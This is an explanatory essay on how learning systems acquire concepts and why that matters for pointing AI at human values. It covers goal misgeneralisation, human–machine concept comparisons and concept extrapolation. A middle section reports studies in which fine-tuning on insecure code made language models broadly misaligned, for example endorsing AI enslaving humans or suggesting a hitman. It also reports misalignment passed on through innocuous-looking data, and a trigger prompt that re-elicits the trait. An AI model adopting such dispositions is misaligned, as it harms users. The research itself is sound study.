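In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

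The agents had two components, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. To find out what each had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. The actor went through the wall all 114 times, although the critic's estimates favored stopping there. The critic had learned to value something like "being at the wall", and the actor had learned "move right".

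Neither component had learned to value the coin, and nothing suggests that either had learned to value reward itself. This supports the reply to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne only weakly, because their argument is about an advanced agent that can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and the CoinRun agent probably can't.

In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then gave it mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Both "yellow thing" and "line" fitted the training perfectly, so the agent's preference for colour over shape must have come from the structure of the network or the way it learned, rather than from the rewards.

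Even an imperfect stand-in for the goal can mislead an agent. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key, including the half they couldn't use.

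Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level taught an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game with cheese instead of a coin, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

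These results fit the strawberry example, in which a few predictable mistakes by the labellers can outweigh the simplicity of "strawberry". Similarly, a few levels in which "move right" fails can outweigh its simplicity. Designers can use this if they know which rival concept to rule out. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), tried to reduce their need to know this in advance. Its agent trained with the coin on the right, then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there. The study reports that the agent generalised correctly.

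### What language models learn from narrow data

A language model already has very many concepts before fine-tuning, so it is even less clear which one the examples pick out. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and nothing drew attention to them. In one task, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone with access to the computer permission to change the copy.

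The model could learn at least two concepts from such data, "write insecure code" or the broader "act like someone who wants to harm the user". It did learn the narrow task, producing insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding problems. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

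In their most informative control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment did not appear. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant who wrote it. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. If so, the model generalised from the best explanation of its examples, much as Steiner feared, although here that explanation was a bad character rather than a fallible labeller.

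The model seems to have learned something between the narrow concept and the broad one. Four out of five answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, and misaligned answers became more common when the questions asked for a reply formatted as code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Two of Betley and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. Erosion alone doesn't explain why training on the same code has no such effect when the user asks for it. They also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. This second result is less certain because the base model answered every question with code, and it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from one that was merely insecure.

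If the narrow concept fitted the data as well as the broad one, a different training run might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both findings suggest that the concepts a model already has strongly influence what it learns from new examples, though a search over the schedules for a single task can't show that no better run exists.

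The process that produced the data can matter even when the data look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a misaligned "teacher" by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the California penal code section on murder). Training a "student" model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This doesn't require the student to have any concept of its teacher. People who inspected the examples one by one would have found nothing wrong with them, so checking the content of labels doesn't guarantee that a system will learn only what that content conveys to a person.

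Designers can also influence what a model learns by describing the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code with the opening instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models showed almost none of the broad misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad code, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

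A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the method on milder traits. The researchers divided 3,372 instructions equally between training and evaluation, and trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brief answers during training, the model was afterwards almost as playful as one trained without the request, but had learned almost none of the brevity. The prompt therefore let them choose which of the two traits the model learned from the same examples. In some cases, training even pushed the model away from the trait that the prompt described.

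The unwanted trait doesn't disappear, however. In the experiment with the "malicious, evil" instruction, a prompt such as "You are evil" brought the misalignment back fairly easily. Telling the model "You write insecure code" or "You write secure code" also worked to some degree. Someone who tested the model only with ordinary prompts could easily conclude that it had never learned the trait.

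## How human-like the concepts of current systems are

Steiner wanted a learner that gives short codes to the concepts people find obvious, so that a few examples would be enough to identify one. Researchers have run many experiments on whether trained systems are like this. Some report human-like concepts in language models, and others report category judgements that no person would make. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "human-like" can mean several things.

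### Five senses of "human-like"

| Sense | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same extension | Both count an olive as food and not as a vehicle | How often people and the system put an object in the same category |
| Same similarity judgements | Both find a strawberry more like a plum than like a fire engine | Odd-one-out choices, or correlation between ratings |
| Same typical members | Both treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin | Correlation with people's ratings of typicality |
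| Same errors | Both mistake a good wax strawberry for a real one | Comparison of mistakes, including on misleading images |
| Same extension to new cases | Both apply a newly taught word to the same unfamiliar objects | Choices after a few labelled examples |

A system's concepts can be human-like in one sense and not in another. A botanist counts cucumbers as fruit and most shoppers don't, but they might still agree about which vegetables look alike.

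A human-like concept can also be wrong. A system that had learned the concept "thing the labellers would call a strawberry" would repeat all the labellers' errors, including the ones its designers wanted it to avoid.

### How to compare judgements of similarity

In an odd-one-out test, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks at random will match another person's choice a third of the time. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. For example, a strawberry and a fire engine seem to have little in common when the third object is a plum, but their shared red color stands out when it is a lump of coal.

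A language model can say in words which of three objects is the odd one out. Researchers can also take a system's internal vectors for the three objects, find the closest pair and count the remaining object as the system's choice. Because people disagree with one another, no predictor can match all their choices. The *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score possible given this disagreement, is about 67% for common objects.

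*Representational similarity analysis* compares many judgements at once. A researcher lists how similar each pair of objects is for people, makes the same list for the machine, and correlates the two lists. The method doesn't require matching parts of the network to parts of a brain.

In this invented example, each cell shows two rankings of a pair of objects, from 6 (most similar) to 1 (least similar). The first comes from people and the second from a network.

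| | Banana | Fire engine | Yellow taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 1 / 1 |
| Banana | | 2 / 2 | 3 / 5 |
| Fire engine | | | 5 / 3 |

The rankings differ by 2 for four pairs and by 0 for the other two, so the squared differences add up to 16. With six pairs, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.54.

People in the example group objects by kind and the network groups them by colour, so they choose a different odd one out in all four possible triplets, despite the moderate correlation. The correlation is positive mainly because both give low ranks to the pairs that share neither kind nor colour.

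### Language models and everyday objects

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only to predict text, as a reverse dictionary. The prompt paired descriptions with words, such as "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon", and then gave a new description for the model to name. With 24 example pairs, the model produced exactly the intended word 89% of the time. Another 66 open models showed similar trends.

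The researchers represented each concept by the model's internal vector for a description of it, which avoids the ambiguity of single words like "bat". The similarities between these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. The vectors also predicted how people rate objects on particular scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 over 52 scales.

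The odd-one-out results were weaker. The model's vectors predicted 52.4% of the choices people had made from pictures, a little over half of the way from chance to the ceiling of 67.7%. The first version of the study, *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025), had reported 63.2% and described it as close to the ceiling, but the lower figure in the accepted version supports a more modest claim.

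The model's vectors did worst on triplets where people had relied mainly on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this to research on people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from that of sighted people.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked models to make the choices themselves. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures. Each judged 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 objects (only 0.44% of the possible triplets), matching trials that people had already completed.

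The researchers derived 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", from each set of choices and gave every object a weight on each one. The dimensions predicted 57% of GPT-3.5's remaining choices and 63% of Gemini's, while dimensions derived from people predicted 64% of people's choices. These figures show only that each system's choices follow a pattern, not that the models agree with people.

The comparison of dimensions is more informative about agreement. People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions by a lenient standard (a correlation above 0.2). By a stricter one (above 0.4), 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human dimension. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model did. This is less surprising for GPT-3.5, which had seen no pictures, than for Gemini, which had.

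Both studies mainly tested similarity judgements, using models that newer ones have since replaced. The test objects were also ordinary, so a network that had learned only "red thing of this shape" could do well on a strawberry, a plum and a fire engine. That triplet doesn't test whether the network can tell real fruit from a plastic copy.

### Vision models before and after correction

A network trained to name what is in a photograph can be good at telling classes apart but still represent the relationships between them oddly. For example, a system that identifies hundreds of makes of car may fail to capture what a car has in common with an aeroplane (Google DeepMind, 2025). Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) measured this problem and tried to correct it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

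The researchers first applied a linear transformation to one large vision model's representations to better predict people's odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of the choices correctly, against a ceiling of 66.7%. Since a linear transformation was enough, much of the information must have been in the model already, but weighted differently. The teacher then judged a large number of new triplets, and the researchers fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its judgements.

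To test the results, they collected new human choices at three levels of abstraction.

| Type of triplet | Models before correction | Models after correction | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects from within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Objects that test a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

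Before correction, the models did best at category boundaries and worst on broad comparisons, where one classifier scored barely above chance. That classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After correction, it placed the lizards near other animals.

Some corrected models scored higher than the agreement among people. This is possible because the researchers scored answers against the majority choice, which a model can match more often than individual people match one another. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5 after the correction.

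Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the same test on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images. Both models did about as well as the better uncorrected vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the corrected ones. Adding language to a vision system did not by itself make its similarity judgements human-like.

### Are the models converging on something?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. If people's concepts reflect that reality too, larger networks might develop human-like concepts. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among text models. The models that named over 70% of the concepts correctly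 had similar internal structures, while those below 50% varied widely.

However, large networks can look alike for uninteresting reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two.

- *Width.* Some measures compare all the pairwise similarities in two networks at once. Even if the networks are unrelated, these measures give a positive score that grows roughly as d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n the number of test items.
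- *Depth.* Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's vector for a strawberry might be paired with the other's vector for a bus. They repeated this many times to see what scores chance alone produces, set a threshold from those scores, and counted only what exceeded it. When a study reported the best pair of layers, they also took the best pair in every shuffle.

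After this correction, the trend towards greater global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. This agreement is measured as the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. For n items, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items, however wide the networks are. Two networks might both place raspberries and cherries among a strawberry's nearest neighbours, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues named the narrower claim that networks converge on shared neighbours the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

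The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so the trend's disappearance doesn't show that global convergence is absent. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the global and neighbourhood measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but concedes there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

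For reference, the most important question about convergence is whether it fixes what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that it does not, because models may converge on a spurious correlation. This is Fodor's disjunction problem. If every network learned "strawberry or good wax copy", they would all agree, but none would have a concept that refers only to strawberries.

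*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) gives a small example of how a shared error can look like convergence. Four different methods of grouping words all placed "crowbar" among the birds. They used the same word vectors, which average the vectors of a word's pieces, and one piece of "crowbar" is "crow". Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "crowbar" were birds. Because the methods shared this flawed input, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. Models trained on much the same web pages may also share flaws, so agreement among them cannot easily replace a comparison with people.

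### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are slower and less accurate at categorising atypical members, such as penguins among birds. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic data sets from this research, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the internal vectors of more than 40 models. The study excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method requires access to those vectors.

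The researchers first used a program to sort the items into clusters based only on a model's vectors, then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

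Xu and colleagues put 91% of objects in the right category, and Du and colleagues put 83% in the right category for GPT-3.5 and 78% for Gemini. These figures sound much better than Shani and colleagues' results, but they come from a different method. Both studies assigned each object to the closest human category, whereas Shani and colleagues' program had to find the categories without being given them. The results are compatible, because human categories are fairly easy to recover from the models' vectors even if they aren't always the most distinct groups.

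Models matched people less closely on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector lies to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* also found low agreement on typicality and other tasks, using more specific examples, such as "grizzly bear" for "bear", that Italian speakers gave for 187 words.

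Shani and colleagues' broadest claim is that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Let X be the set of items and C a way of sorting them into clusters. They score C by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster).

The first term measures how much information an item's cluster gives about which item it is. With eight items, it is 1 bit if they form two equal clusters and 3 bits if each has its own cluster. The second term is lower when clusters are tight, and β sets the balance between the terms. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people give up compactness for richer meaning.

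This conclusion is less secure than the other two. The score measures distance in the models' own vector spaces, and the clustering program searches for groups with small squared distances. Clusters fitted to a model's vectors should therefore score better than categories people formed without using those vectors, whatever purpose people's categories serve.

The typicality result also has limits, because distances between a model's vectors can understate how closely its answers agree with people's. When Du and colleagues tested the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those computed from its vectors correlated at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for vectors.

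Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, tested extension directly by asking AI systems whether objects belong to categories. They reasoned that a system might answer a question like "Is a car a vehicle?" just by retrieving a pattern from its training text, so they also asked questions that few people would write down, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?". Using objects from a classic study by Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, they compared the systems' answers with people's, both for each object's usual category and for mismatched ones.

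The systems differed from people in surprising ways. They put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing, counted several vegetables as fruit, and classified objects from other categories as "weapons". Some of these answers might be defensible, since a botanist would call a cucumber a fruit and almost any heavy tool can serve as a weapon. A system that follows expert usage would then look less human-like while getting the extension right. It is much harder to defend classifying words as vehicles.

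### Taking a new word to new cases

If a teacher shows someone three strawberries and calls each a "fep", the learner will probably apply the word only to other strawberries. If the three examples are a strawberry, a banana and a carrot, "fep" more likely means something like "food from plants". *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) tested adults and several vision models on this kind of generalisation, using the same images. The table gives the share of new images to which each learner extended the word.

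| Learner | Same broad category, after examples of one basic type | Same broad category, after varied examples | Unrelated category, after varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 25% | 83% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| DINOv2-base | 50% | 83% | 42% |
| Raw pixels | 75% | 75% | 42% |

Adults judged how broad a word was by how varied its examples were. OpenCLIP, which learned from images with captions, did this too, although it extended the word less readily than adults after varied examples. DINOv2-base, which learned from images without labels, often extended words to unrelated things, such as applying a word for vehicles to a turtle. The study attributes this partly to a permissive threshold for accepting a match. Each model's percentages are based on only 12 or 48 cases, so small differences mean little.

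Making a model's similarity judgements more human-like can improve how well it generalises. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave vision models one labelled image per class, the versions corrected in this way did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons.

### Errors that people would not make

Teachers can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question about that line will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) made this argument precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

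Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible use as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation a person might have that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A person who answers them all correctly therefore understands the concept. The same is true of a model if models can misunderstand only in the ways people do. A model that answers them all correctly but still has the wrong interpretation has what they call *potemkin understanding*.

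"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. The paper also measures how common such failures are in seven models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL), using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

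When asked to recognise examples, the models answered about 27% of the yes-or-no questions incorrectly. This is reported as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 corresponds to random guessing.

The argument depends on the premise that people who can define a concept can also use it. That seems right for a haiku but is less obvious for Pareto optimality, which a student may define perfectly and then fail to spot in a table of payoffs. The rates also come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may have lower rates. The rhyme case is stronger evidence than the averages, since it is hard to imagine a person who would explain the scheme, break it and notice the failure without having tried to rhyme.

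*Adversarial examples* are another kind of unfamiliar error. Someone alters a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, and a classifier's answer changes completely. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier adds them up with weights that average 0.01 in size, and an attacker moves each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by

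150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15,

although no single pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes they often behave roughly like one.

Some unaltered photographs also fool networks far more often than people, and the ImageNet-A test consists of such images. The correction by Muttenthaler and colleagues raised every model's accuracy on this test, by up to 9.5 percentage points, so more human-like similarity judgements go with somewhat more human-like errors. But nobody chose the photographs to fool the corrected models, so the result doesn't show how those models would fare against an attacker who searches for their weaknesses.

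### What would count as evidence

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, compares its question to the older problem of studying the concepts of animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, who cannot simply report them. The tests scientists developed for that purpose can also be used on machines. The abstract argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal parts of what people mean by "concept" that earlier research overlooked.

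This suggests that researchers should be cautious about giving machines tests designed for people. Infant tests and student exams both rely on assumptions about how the people taking them fail. If a toddler can sort toy animals from toy vehicles, a psychologist can reasonably infer a good deal about what else the toddler can do. Researchers can infer much less from a network's identical score, because abilities that occur together in a child may not occur together in the network. They have to test each ability separately.

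An unusual error does not always show that a concept is missing. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. In the paper's own task, people sorted new images into 18 invented classes and agreed with the intended label only 63% of the time, partly because some edges were hard to see. The networks could distinguish those features well, so a comparison of raw scores would not have separated differences in perception from differences in understanding.

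*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* tested networks for particular properties that Fodor's theory of concepts requires, such as the ability to reuse a concept in a new setting. The networks passed several of these tests, but the paper leaves open whether the concepts cause the networks' behaviour, and says that answering this will require new methods for analysing the networks' internal states.

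People also use theories about what makes something the kind of thing it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that they assume skunks share some underlying nature. To test whether a model does too, a researcher could describe a skunk that someone has dyed and groomed to look exactly like a cat. A photograph of a typical skunk, or a rating of how skunk-like it looks, cannot test this. If the model says the animal is still a skunk, it may only be repeating a familiar story, so the researcher should also ask what the animal's offspring will look like and whether it is safe to corner.

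## Whether pointing at values requires human-like concepts

Current systems sort some things as people do and other things quite differently. How much the differences matter depends on what a designer needs the concepts for. One argument holds that a powerful system can pursue what people value only if its concepts extend to new cases as human concepts do:

1. A system's concept can agree with the human one on every training case and differ from it on new cases.
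2. A strong optimiser will reach new cases, because the options that score best are often ones that nobody has tried.
3. The way people extend a concept to a new case depends partly on human dispositions and values.
4. So a strong optimiser that pursues what people value needs concepts that extend as theirs do.

The strawberry, grue and coin examples all support the first premise. The argument's other steps are more open to dispute.

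### A burrito with something extra inside

In a comment beneath *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a reader imagines an AI with superhuman engineering skill that is meant to make a burrito. Its designers show it millions of acceptable burritos, as well as millions of unacceptable burritos and other objects. They then ask it to build something more like the good examples than the bad ones. The commenter expects this to fail disastrously if the AI judges likeness by what it can scan. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would count as good, because it matches the good examples in every other respect and no bad example contained such a robot either.

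Suppose a scan records 1,000 yes-or-no features, and a typical bad burrito differs from a typical good one in 30 of them. The burrito with the robot differs from the good one in 1 feature and from the bad one in 31, so a rule based on overall distance easily accepts it. Another million examples wouldn't help, because they would all be things that people or nature can already make, which are a small fraction of what this AI can make.

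The example shows that the learned concept would permit the dangerous burrito, but not why the AI would build one. It might do so because it is optimising for the highest score. If a new, toxic molecule kept the filling at exactly the colour and moisture of the best examples, optimisation would favour adding it.

Steiner, who wrote the post, replied that the system should compare examples using features it has learned from observing the world, not raw scans. He doubted that even a superintelligence would learn a feature for "safe for humans to eat" from a million scans of burritos. He would trust it more if it had also seen people eat burritos and what happened to them afterwards. This is a good answer to the toxic burrito, because a system can learn to predict illness. It is less helpful for a burrito filled with meat grown from human cells, which might harm nobody. People would have to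 decide whether that burrito is acceptable, because the system couldn't learn the answer from observing past meals.

### When a concept splinters

Medicine has faced a case like this. A person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function used to stop at nearly the same time, so doctors had little need to say which one determined death. With ventilators, a patient's heart could keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. The features that defined a concept occur together in one model of the world but not in another, and it is no longer clear how the concept applies.

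Armstrong calls extending a concept across such a break *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), a podcast interview, discusses when this is possible and whether there is only one way to do it. After ventilators came into use, there was more than one way to extend the concept of death, and people could not have chosen between them just by examining patients more closely. Many countries came to count the permanent loss of brain function as death, partly because of people's views on when doctors should stop treatment and when surgeons may remove organs.

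Robert Miles's *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* responds to ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a system to report truthfully what it knows. One goal of that work is to avoid teaching the system human values. The system would learn only human concepts, from value-neutral questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and people would use its answers to judge plans by their own values. Miles objects that some plans may lead to situations so strange that people would revise the concepts they use to describe the world. How they revised them would depend on their values, which the neutral questions leave out by design. A system could therefore learn people's current concepts perfectly and still not know how people would extend them.

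For example, suppose a thief replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy. An insurer and an owner whose grandmother wore the diamond could agree on all the physical facts, yet the insurer might say the diamond is still on the pedestal in every sense that matters, while the owner might say it is gone.

Miles's claim is too strong if it covers every new case. If the thief leaves a piece of glass instead, the diamond is gone regardless of anyone's values, even if the trick is new. Many unfamiliar cases are like this. The third premise is most convincing in cases that the existing concept doesn't settle.

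*Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2019) suggests thinking of concepts as tools for achieving our values, which gives a reason to expect values to matter in such cases. For example, a botanist can tell a gardener a seedling's species, but whether it is a "weed" depends on what the gardener wants in that flower bed. If many other concepts are partly like "weed", a mind with different purposes would have reason to draw their boundaries differently.

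Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, draws a similar conclusion about ethics in the ninth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may disagree because they have different values, or because they start from the same values and refine them differently. There may be no objectively correct way to refine values, but people can still care a great deal that an AI uses theirs. They may also disagree about whose way an AI should use, just as they disagree about whose values it should serve.

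People can also extend a concept to a new case in a way that is wrong by their own standards. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* uses the term *conceptual misalignment* for cases where an existing concept seems to fit a new technology, but applying it doesn't express the values that the people using the concept would endorse on reflection. Someone might call a chatbot a "friend" because it is always available, then find on reflection that it lacks what she values in friends. An AI that copied people's first reactions would copy mistakes like this.

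Carlsmith also argues that the danger should not be exaggerated, because borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. If you value life and find a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make it a doubtful case of life may also mean that it has less of what you value. This makes an occasional mistake less worrying, but it is less reassuring about an optimiser trying to create as much "life" as possible, which might produce enormous numbers of such patterns because they take few resources to make.

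### Experiments with mazes and moral scores

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tests a narrower claim, that a system which ignores a person's concepts will misread her values. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, where standard methods assume that the person plans with an accurate model of her surroundings. But people often use a simplified model, which the researchers call a *construal*. If someone stands in a bike lane because she hasn't noticed it, a system that assumes she has noticed could wrongly infer that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

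In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may wrongly conclude she likes it better.

The researchers turned this into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Large blocks stood in the way, but some contained "notches", slightly lighter squares that a person could walk through. Simulated people either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and they preferred either pink or yellow. Each of these four kinds of person walked through three mazes. One program inferred only the reward R from the path ζ. Another also inferred the construal T̃, using

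P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so she reached the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The program that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the other program correctly identified pink.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that pink and yellow are equally likely favourites, that half of all people overlook notches, and that someone who sees a way to both goals goes to her favourite 95% of the time. She goes to yellow in two mazes where pink lies behind notches, and to pink in one where both are in the open. The reward-only program compares these probabilities:

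- if she prefers pink: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0024
- if she prefers yellow: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0451

It concludes that the chance she prefers yellow is 95%. The other program allows for an even chance that she overlooked the notches, in which case yellow was her only option in two of the mazes:

- if she prefers pink: ½ × 0.0024 + ½ × 0.95 ≈ 0.476
- if she prefers yellow: ½ × 0.0451 + ½ × 0.05 ≈ 0.048

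It concludes that the chance she prefers pink is about 91%.

The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred the preference, and at least 98% did so in each of the other cases. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the reward-only program. These figures come from only four scenarios, so the hardest case is better evidence than the correlations. A real person might overlook any of countless things, but Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the successful program the one simplification it needed to consider.

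They also cite a mathematical limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

γ × R_max ÷ (1 − γ)² × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. R_max is the largest reward, and D measures how much the result of a single step can differ between the real and the construed world, from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and D = 2, the limit is 180, but two total scores can't differ by more than 20 with those rewards. The formula allows a large loss but doesn't show that one occurs, so the simulation is more useful evidence.

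The study supports a weaker conclusion than the fourth step of the argument. The successful program's model included the notches and the fact that a person might not know about them. The program had to represent the person's concepts, including their gaps, but it did not have to share them.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether sharing human concepts helps an agent learn human values. They gave each of 100 imaginary actions a random morality score m from −3 to 3. The agent repeatedly chose from ten of the actions and received a noisy reward centred on the chosen action's score. To help it generalise, the researchers gave it a table of how similar the actions were, where actions i and j had similarity 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|. They then corrupted the table by replacing up to 80 of the scores used to compute it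 with random ones, and ran each of two kinds of agent 4,500 times.

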